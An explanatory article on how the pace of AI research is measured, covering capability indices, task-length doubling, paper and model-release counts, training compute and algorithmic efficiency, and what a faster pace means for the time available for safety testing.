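# Is AI research speeding up? How its pace is measured and what a faster pace does to safety work

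## What it means for AI research to speed up

AI research is the work of making artificial intelligence systems more capable by devising training methods, running experiments, assembling computing power and turning the results into models people can use. It speeds up when one year brings more progress than the year before. METR, an outside evaluator, judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was improving them about twice as fast as before.

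The pace matters for safety because it "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Testing a model, finding its faults and devising safeguards take time, and models keep changing while that work goes on.

### Level, speed and acceleration

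People who say AI is moving fast may mean that models are very capable, that they are improving quickly, that they are improving exponentially, or that their improvement is speeding up.

A capability score describes a single moment, so measuring speed takes at least two scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, combines each model's results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a score on a single scale. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a score of 125.8, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a score of 150. That is a gain of 24 points in about two years and five months, or roughly 10 points a year. Finding out whether the rate rose or fell over that period takes at least one more measurement. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describes speed,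 and capabilities can improve rapidly even if the rate has not changed for years.

Exponential growth causes the most confusion. A quantity grows exponentially at a steady rate when its doubling time is constant. Suppose the longest task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it, starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. The table compares this with a case in which the doubling time drops to three and a half months after month 14.

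| Month | Steady growth: task length | Gain since previous row | Doublings so far | Accelerating growth: task length | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | 0 | 1 hour | 0 |
| 7 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 21 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 3 | 16 hours | 4 |
| 28 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 4 | 64 hours | 6 |

Under steady growth, the gains grow from one hour to eight, so a chart with hours on its vertical axis shows a line that curves upward. The length still doubles every seven months. After *t* months it is L(t) = L(0) × 2^(t/7), and taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ L(t) = log₂ L(0) + t/7. On a logarithmic axis, where equal heights stand for equal multiples, this is a straight line with a slope of one-seventh of a doubling per month. The slope is constant, so there is no acceleration on this scale, even though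 the length grows 3.3-fold every year. In the accelerating case, the slope doubles after month 14, and yearly growth rises from 3.3-fold to almost 11-fold.

METR (2026) described its early findings on task length as "a steady exponential increase." But according to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's chart has done much to create an impression of acceleration, especially its 12-hour estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.6. The newsletter also notes that the chart is logarithmic.

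Measured in hours, every growing exponential accelerates, because each doubling adds more hours than the last. Counting doublings instead separates what anyone extending the old trend would have expected from what is new. A forecaster who knew the seven-month doubling time at month 0 would have predicted 16 hours at month 28, so 64 hours would have been a surprise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of task lengths because that puts progress on a roughly straight line, and uses ECI scores without transforming them. In practice, acceleration means an upward bend on a scale where steady progress would look straight, and a different choice of scale can give a different answer.

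Even when a trend has clearly accelerated, the shape of the acceleration can remain uncertain. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of its measures, including a straight line, two lines that meet at a break, and a hyperbola that rises without limit as it approaches a particular date. Several of the accelerating curves fit each measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

A one-off jump differs from a lasting speed-up because the trend line may continue at its old slope from a higher level. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered such explanations for a sudden rise in Anthropic's results with its Mythos model. The company had been lagging on the ECI and may simply have caught up. Or it may have increased computing power unusually sharply for one round of training, which would bring later capabilities forward at a rate it could not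 sustain.

Every claim of acceleration also needs a baseline, the earlier rate of progress to which the present rate is compared. If the baseline is unusually slow, an ordinary pace looks like a surge. METR itself cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been abnormally low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Baselines also differ between studies that seem to agree. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Epoch AI's *faster* period on the ECI begins in April 2024, so nearly the same months count as slow in one comparison and fast in the other. Both studies found that the pace nearly doubled, but METR measured a change within one company and Epoch AI measured a change across the leading models of all developers.

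### What a faster year does to a safety project

Epoch AI estimates that its capability index, the ECI, rose about 8 points a year before its growth sped up in 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. At these rates, a year now brings about 1.9 times as much progress as before (15/8), and progress that once took 12 months takes about 6.4 months (12 × 8/15).

If a team starts a 12-month project on detecting deception in the best current model, the best model will be 8 points better by the time the team finishes at the old rate, and 15 points better at the new rate. On the ECI, GPT-5 is about 8 points above OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and about 15 points above o1-preview, an early version of o1. At the new rate, the team's method has to work across nearly twice the gap, or the team has to redo part of its work on newer models. To finish when the best model is only 8 points better,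 the team would have to complete the project in 6.4 months. That deadline depends heavily on the ratio of the new rate to the old one. A ratio of 1.3 would leave 9.2 months, and a ratio of 3 would leave four.

A given rise on an index doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in danger. A fifteen-point rise might come mostly from better mathematics and barely affect what the team is studying, while a small rise might bring a new ability that defeats the team's method. The arithmetic shows only how much models improve on the index during a project. How much of the project remains useful depends on what the team is testing and on whether AI tools also shorten the team's own work.

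### From inputs to use

AI progress happens in stages. The inputs are researchers, computing power (compute) and AI tools, which together produce research output such as papers and training methods. Developers use the methods to build models, whose capability is measured with tests. They release some of those models, which people and firms then use. One stage can change speed without the others doing so, so a measurement of one stage is weak evidence about the others.

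AI tools can speed up some parts of research without speeding up others. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that large gaps remained in Claude's judgment in choosing goals in engineering and research. A laboratory with such a tool may run many more experiments in a month without getting better at deciding which ones are worth running.

Faster research also speeds up the improvement of models by a smaller factor, because methods are only part of what makes a model better. Researchers often measure the combined effect as effective compute, which is training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency rises as better methods reach a fixed level of capability with less compute. To use invented figures, if compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, effective compute grows 12-fold. If research then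 doubles its pace, efficiency grows ninefold a year, which used to take two years. Compute still grows fourfold, so effective compute grows 36-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the new growth rate is log 36 / log 12, or 1.44 times the old one, so doubling the pace of research on methods raises the growth rate of effective compute by 44%.

Serial time similarly limits gains. It is the calendar time a project needs because some steps can't start until others finish, however many people or machines are available. For example, nobody can test a finished model before its training run ends. Suppose a 12-month project contains four months of such waiting and eight months of human work. If AI tools make the human work ten times as fast, the project takes 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 months, or 2.5 times as fast overall. Even if the human work took no time at all, the project would still take four months.

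Anthropic's figures show a gap of this kind. The Indian Express reports that employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both numbers could be true if about 45% of the original calendar time went to things AI doesn't speed up. The employees could also be overestimating their productivity, and Infobae reports that METR treated their answers as very weak evidence.

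"More productive" has no fixed meaning. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research asked Anthropic to state its view precisely and suggested "serial labor acceleration" as one possible measure. This is roughly how much faster each employee would have to work to match the help that AI gives, rather than how many extra employees would be needed. The two differ because some steps have to wait for others, so ten people working at normal speed cannot always replace one person working ten times as fast. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog rejected the fraction of work that AI does as a measure, because having AI changes what work a company takes on.

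A finished model's benchmark score is a lagging indicator, meaning that it shows a change only after the change has happened. Researchers made the advances behind the score before or during training, and the public can usually test the model only after its release. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased when METR published its findings in November. An index built from public models would have missed all three. Indicators from earlier in the research process, such as staff surveys, are available sooner but are weaker evidence of what models can do.

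Anthropic has acted on its expectations where scores lag behind progress. On November 10, 2026, it declared that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its general pace of progress and on how capable it expected future models to be, not on observations of current models.

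Release schedules can also mislead in the other direction. If a developer starts publishing three intermediate versions instead of one, a chart gains points and may seem to show faster progress, even though the best model at the end of the year is no better than it would have been. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing lines between successive record-setting models and reading off a value for each day, so that more frequent releases would not by themselves count as faster progress.

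The use of AI models can also become an input to research, since a developer can put a new model to work in its own research before anyone outside has access to it. If models come to build more capable successors, which then do the same, the result is recursive self-improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. At Anthropic in late 2026, people still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

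The remaining questions are whether AI research has sped up and whether safety work has less time as a result. A faster pace does not necessarily mean less time. If researchers publish many more papers but models improve no faster than before, evaluators lose no testing time. If models do improve faster, a developer could still hold each one back for longer tests. Competition could cut testing short even at a steady pace. The most direct link between speed and lost time is the feedback loop. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when a model does more of the research, its successor arrives sooner, and each round leaves less time to verify that the new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

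## Counting papers and model releases

Papers and models are the most visible products of AI research, and anyone can count them from public records. Both counts have risen quickly, but they are hard to interpret as measures of progress because researchers decide how much work goes into a paper and companies decide how much improvement goes into a release.

### Growth in the number of papers

Researchers post much of their AI work on arXiv, a public archive that does not require peer review. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) reports that new AI papers arrived there more than 39 hours apart on average until 1994, and at a rate of nearly four an hour by 2019. That is roughly a 150-fold increase in 25 years, or a doubling every three and a half years. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) counted monthly papers in four arXiv categories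 that cover artificial intelligence, machine learning and neural computing, and found a doubling time of about 23 months, or growth of 44% a year.

Counts that reach beyond arXiv show much slower growth. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average increase of about 9% a year. In 2024 the increase was only 6.3%. The institute used software to pick out AI papers in OpenAlex, a database that also covers journals, conference proceedings and books. Part of arXiv's faster growth may therefore come from researchers who used to publish only in journals and now also post their papers on arXiv.

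Stanford HAI's count stops at 2024, and newer figures from arXiv suggest the opposite. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives monthly totals for all of computer science, which includes AI. Researchers submitted 114,533 papers from January to October 2025 and 156,364 in the same months of 2026, a rise of 36.5%. The October total alone rose 47.4%.

To find out whether growth itself had quickened, Chen and colleagues fitted a trend line that could bend in January 2023:

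log y(t) = α + βt + δ·[t ≥ t₀] + γ·max(0, t − t₀) + seasonal terms

Here y(t) is the number of papers in month t, and t₀ is January 2023. The monthly growth rate on the logarithmic scale is β before that date and β + γ after it, so a positive γ means acceleration. The term δ applies only from January 2023 on and allows for a one-off jump in the number of papers, so that the jump isn't mistaken for a lasting change in growth. The team chose January 2023 in advance instead of searching for the date that made the acceleration look largest.

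Chen and colleagues found acceleration, but its size depends on the baseline. Yearly growth rose from 9.5% in 2020–2022 to 25.2% in 2023–2025, a factor of 2.6. With the whole period from 2010 to 2022 as the baseline, it rose from 22.7% to 29.5%, a factor of 1.3. Much of the larger factor comes from slow growth between 2020 and 2022. The standard errors are about two percentage points or less, so chance is unlikely to explain either rise. Chen and colleagues also caution that the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the change.

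It also doesn't show that the number of AI papers in particular is growing faster than it used to. Even the 36.5% rise in 2026 is below the 44% a year that Krenn and colleagues' doubling time implies for AI papers up to 2020. But the two figures cover different fields, and AI papers could be growing much faster than the rest of computer science.

Conference submissions have risen as well. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). That is growth of about 18% a year, broadly in line with arXiv's computer science papers over the same period, though we can't tell from two years' totals whether the rate changed in between. ICLR, another large conference, received 19,797 submissions for its 2026 meeting, according to *ICLR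 2026 Submission Storm* (2025), by a forum user called root. Adding the two conferences' totals would count some work twice, because authors can submit a paper to one after the other rejects it.

### Why more papers need not mean more progress

The simplest reason a field publishes more papers is that it has more researchers. If the number of researchers grows 30% and the average researcher writes as much as before, the number of papers also grows 30%. Progress grows by the same proportion only if the newcomers' work adds as much as everyone else's and useful results have not become harder to find.

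Economists have found that they often do become harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb wrote the growth that research produces as a product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. They estimated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity had fallen to less than one-eighteenth of what it was then. Counting chip researchers would therefore have suggested that progress was speeding up enormously when its rate was constant. The study didn't cover AI research, where productivity may have fallen more slowly or even risen, and the growing number of AI papers doesn't show which.

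AI tools have also made papers easier to write. Chen and colleagues describe systems that propose hypotheses, run experiments and report the results, and they cite evaluations that found missing analyses and weakly supported conclusions in such work. They say they wrote their own paper with substantial help from language models and that most papers in the field are now written this way. For its 2026 position paper track, which publishes arguments about the field rather than experimental results, NeurIPS required authors to write the text substantially themselves, explaining that AI-written papers pose "an acute risk for the peer review system" (NeurIPS, 2026). If writing took up a quarter of a researcher's time and a tool cut that to almost nothing, the researcher could publish about a third more papers with no improvement in the experiments.

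Authors can also divide the same research into more papers. Chen and colleagues encountered this while building a tool that recommends new papers based partly on their authors' past work. After one researcher posted two closely related papers six days apart, the team changed the scoring so that papers in such a burst share the credit.

Paper counts also leave out a growing part of the work that matters most for frontier models. Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5%, but companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI recorded for 2025, and universities produced one. Stanford HAI found that companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six of the top 100 of 2024, although the 2024 list may change as citations accumulate. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. If a company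 finds a method that halves the cost of training a model, it can now keep the method unpublished, and paper counts will miss it.

### How often companies release models

Model counts reflect AI companies' work more closely than paper counts do, but the trend depends heavily on which models are included. Stanford HAI's broad count of notable models, which uses Epoch AI's data, peaked at 119 in 2023, then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Epoch AI adds models from past years to its list, so the latest totals may still rise. Counts limited to the leading companies' main models have risen instead.

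In a social media post, Mollick (2026), a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, argued that companies whose AI could improve itself even to a limited extent should be releasing products and models more and more often. He saw this happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), published the next day, tested the claim by counting major public models, excluding minor updates, from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives each company's yearly average over the first ten quarters.

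| Developer | Major releases, 2023 to mid-2026 | Releases in the last four quarters | Yearly average before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Google | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | 1.2 |

SwiftAlerts concluded that only Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models at an accelerating rate. By its count, Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate over the period and OpenAI had more than doubled its own. It treated Google's cluster of releases in the second quarter of 2026 as catching up. On the averages in the table, however, Google's rate rose 2.5-fold, compared with about 2.1-fold at Anthropic and OpenAI. Excluding Google therefore depends on how the timing of its releases is interpreted. With five or six releases a year, adding or dropping one model also changes a company's rate by nearly a fifth.

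SwiftAlerts seems to have missed at least one model. It wrote that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, dated April 8, 2026, with an ECI score of 154.6. That is close to the 155.1 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released seven weeks earlier. Including Muse Spark would raise Meta's recent total from zero to one, which is still lower than its earlier total.

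In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) measured the days between releases of 67 main models from seven companies between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. The average gap was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and eight in 2026. Much of this shortening came from new competitors. If one company releases a model every 56 days and six others start doing the same at different times, the average gap across the industry falls from 56 days to eight, even though no company has sped up.

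Individual companies did speed up, although none releases models nearly as often as the industry as a whole. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Segreto found that Google's gap widened in 2026, while SwiftAlerts found Google catching up that year. The two counts agree on Anthropic and OpenAI, so the speedup at those companies is fairly secure, but they disagree on whether Google sped up or slowed down. Segreto, too, missed Muse Spark.

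A rise in releases is not enough to support Mollick's argument. SwiftAlerts points out that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could produce the same pattern as self-improving AI. Companies could also release models sooner by spending less time testing them. Segreto attributes part of the latest halving to companies releasing improvements in smaller steps instead of saving them for a yearly flagship, a change they can make only once. He still extends the trend to around 2030, when the industry would release a model every day. For Google alone, his projection either reaches that rate in 2029 or never reaches it, depending on which year's change he extends.

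### Splitting one release into four

Suppose a company's research improves its best model by 12 points on some capability index every year. In the first year it saves everything for December and releases one model that is 12 points better than the last. The next year it releases a model every quarter, each three points better than the one before. Yearly progress is the number of releases multiplied by the average gain per release, and it hasn't changed:

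1 × 12 = 4 × 3 = 12 points

Releases now come every three months instead of every twelve. Users benefit because they get the first nine points of improvement months earlier, but the research is moving no faster.

Real releases vary even more in size. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare several models with their predecessors in the same series.

| New model | Days since its predecessor | Change in ECI score |
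|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28 | +3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | +5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | +2.0 |

A count of releases treats Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 equally, though the gain from 4.6 was nearly eight times as large. The smallest differences may be noise, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 runs from 152.3 to 163.1. Segreto himself calls release frequency "marketing noise" unless the gain per release holds steady while the time between releases shrinks. Measuring that gain requires a capability test, and a count of releases adds little to the test's scores.

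### How long a model stays in first place

Another measure of the pace is how long the best public model stays in first place. Jaeho Lee, a researcher at Epoch AI, examined this with the ECI, and The Decoder reported his results in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead then changed hands 17 times before Epoch AI published the finding in mid-2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months.

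A model can lose first place quickly because progress is fast or because several companies are close together, and the seven-week figure doesn't separate the two. Suppose two equally good companies each follow the quarterly schedule from the example, with their releases evenly staggered. A new model then takes the lead every six and a half weeks. The lead would change just as often if both companies improved at half the speed, since each new model would still be slightly better than its rival's last one. GPT-4's long time in first place is also a poor baseline, because it is a single case from a time when few companies had a comparable model.

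Small measurement errors can also add or remove changes of leader. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 15 points a year since 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. The uncertainty ranges around individual scores are several times wider than two points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.0, which is 0.3 points below the 161.3 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro from April. Slightly different benchmark results could have put Fable 5 ahead. Short stays at the top are therefore weak evidence of acceleration, though they are good evidence of close competition.

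### When the strongest models stay inside the company

Release counts can also hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 12 points in one year and 24 the next, while the company releases one model a year, each 12 points better than the last. Outsiders see steady progress even though the pace of research inside the company has doubled. After two years, the company's best internal model is 12 points ahead of its best public one.

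Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how much can happen before a public release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partner organizations in Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix bugs, while the public had no access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, but doesn't show how many this model found. SwiftAlerts counted only publicly available models, so Mythos Preview would not have counted toward Anthropic's April total.

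A company can spread its progress over many small releases and hold back its best models in the same year. Anthropic released a main model about every 29 days in the first half of 2026, by Segreto's count, and some of those were small steps. In November, it still had not released the three models it had finished training since July. Counting its releases may therefore have overstated its pace in the spring and understated it by the autumn.

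## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Companies commit computing power to a model months before anyone outside can test it, so growth in training compute could give earlier evidence about pace than papers or releases do. But progress depends on how much compute developers have and how much capability they get from it, and outsiders usually have to estimate both.

### Estimating compute from the outside

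Epoch AI keeps a public database of training compute, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes what its staff do when a developer doesn't report a figure. If they know the model's size and the amount of training data, they count the operations. For a language model that uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every token (a word or piece of a word), the rule is:

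training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

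If the design is secret, the staff can work from the hardware instead. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of time on V100 chips. A V100 can perform up to 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed an average of 30% of that speed, because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. With 86,400 seconds in a day, this gives:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

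When researchers know neither a model's design nor its training hardware, they estimate its training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which can score higher by computing for longer before they answer. The method also can't be used to measure efficiency, because a model that scores well due to better training methods will look as if it used more compute.

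Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three either way in its most confident estimates and a factor of 31 in speculative ones. *Estimation* gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. A trend fitted to many models is more reliable than any single estimate, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

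There is little data for fitting a trend in training compute for 2026. Epoch AI's list of 33 models that used at least 10²⁵ operations stops in mid-2025. It has no figure for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and its successors, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, GPT-5.5 or OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run.

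### Fivefold growth every year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. xAI's Grok 3, released 23 months after GPT-4, was trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 22 times GPT-4's figure, or almost exactly fivefold growth a year. Grok 4 used only slightly more than Grok 3, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

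If training compute grows fivefold each year, a training run is 125 times as large after three years, but this growth counts as acceleration only if the yearly multiple rises, say from five to eight. A single average since 2020 can't show whether the multiple has risen, and the most recent data can't either, because it lacks estimates for 2026 models.

There is some reason to expect growth in training compute to slow. Spending on training rises about 3.5x a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, which together account for the fivefold growth. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If the largest runs keep growing at 5x, they will need an ever larger share of the world's chips. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI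 expects developers to stop lengthening them at around nine months, which they would reach in about 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

The models trained with the most compute have not always been the most capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5x a year would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

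OpenAI could do this because of a change in post-training, the phase that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text (pretraining). Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In September 2024, the first reasoning models showed that extra post-training could improve a model at least as much as extra pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round figures, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match an older one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, about a ninefold saving. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the saving is rough and that the saving varies by benchmark.

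Progress on the ECI sped up in 2024, while the best models' training runs were growing slowly, so larger final runs probably don't explain the speed-up. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR also found that compute didn't cause the company's more recent speed-up.

### How much less compute the same result needs

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute it takes to reach the same capability a year later. Suppose a model scores 150 on a capability index after a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a year later another model reaches the same score with 1 × 10²⁵. Better methods have cut the compute needed to one-sixth, so efficiency has risen sixfold.

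Matching pairs like this are rare, so researchers usually fit an equation to many models. A simple version is:

capability = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × years + constant

If ten times as much compute adds *a* points to a score, and a year of better methods adds *b* points with compute unchanged, then the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(b/a) each year. For example, if *a* is 10 and *b* is 7.8, the factor is 10^0.78, or about six.

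The estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on *a*, the number of points that tenfold compute adds. If *a* is 5, the same 7.8 points a year imply a 36-fold gain in efficiency, and if it is 20, they imply a 2.5-fold gain. The effects of compute and efficiency are hard to separate because compute and methods have improved together, and many of the compute figures could be several times too high or too low.

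Published estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the lowest in 2024 by studying how accurately older language models predicted text. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 6x by combining compute estimates with a capability score based on around 40 benchmarks. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated 16x to 60x for catch-up progress, which is the reduction in training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability.

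| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | What stays fixed | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3x | Accuracy in predicting text | Too low, because it leaves out post-training |
| Epoch AI | About 6x | Score across many benchmarks, for frontier models | Either, depending on the estimated effect of compute |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | A capability level that earlier models had reached | Too high, if later models are better prepared for the tests |

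Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds fixed. Reasoning techniques can greatly improve a model's benchmark scores without making it better at predicting text, so these gains appear in studies of benchmarks but not in studies of prediction. Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Developers learn what the popular tests reward, and test questions end up in training data.

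Catching up is also easier than being first. A developer who wants to match last year's best model can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. The small model then looks extremely efficient because the estimate leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. A company building the most capable model has no stronger model to copy, so a 60x gain in catch-up efficiency doesn't mean that its next model benefits from 60 times as much effective compute.

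The estimates range from 3x in 2024 to as much as 60x at the end of 2025, mostly because their methods differ. Each is also an average over several years of models, so the increase doesn't establish that progress accelerated. To show acceleration, a single method would have to give a higher rate for recent years than for earlier ones.

### Compute for experiments

The final training run is only a small part of the compute that goes into a model. Researchers first test training methods, data mixtures and model designs on a smaller scale. According to press reports that Epoch AI analyzed, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year. Training GPT-4.5, the company's largest run, probably cost somewhat less than $500 million, which would have been less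 than a tenth of that total.

Estimates of training compute can therefore fall while a company's research effort grows. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, the year it released GPT-5 with its smaller training run.

AI tools can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running it still takes chips and time, so experiments may limit the speed of research. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a month and its researchers think of 150 worth running. If AI tools raise the number worth running to 1,500, the laboratory can still run only 100. It may choose better ones, stop failing ones sooner or find ways to test ideas with less compute, so research can still speed up, though by much less than tenfold. OpenAI seems to have met this limit with GPT-5. Epoch AI believes that applying the new post-training to a model as large as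 GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than the company had time or compute to run.

The number of experiments a lab can run also depends on how large they need to be. Some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so test models may have to grow along with the frontier. OpenAI spent 1.8 times as much on research compute in 2025 as in 2024, and because chips were about 1.5 times as cost-effective, it got roughly 2.7 times as much computing. That would have allowed 2.7 times as many experiments as in 2024 if small ones remained informative, but only about half as many if each had needed five times as much compute, in line with the growth of the largest training runs.

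New data centers will loosen the limit. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the time could complete that many each month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, though both figures include the cost of serving customers.

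METR (2026) estimated the cost of efficiency gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor, excluding compute for experiments. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary attempts by AI agents, METR concluded that the agents were better value than people only for budgets below some point between zero and $3,000. The contest suits AI agents in one respect, because its experiments are small and cheap. At a frontier developer, a single test can occupy thousands of chips, so labor is a smaller part of the cost and saving it matters less.

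### OpenAI's perplexity measure

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released on November 22, 2026, gives figures that reflect the combined effect of compute and better methods on pretraining. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that they hadn't seen in training.

For each token in the test text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Averaged over *N* tokens, the score is:

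log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. A model that always narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates would have a perplexity of 10. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
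| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing major results on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi writes that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onward. OpenAI attributes the steep change in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

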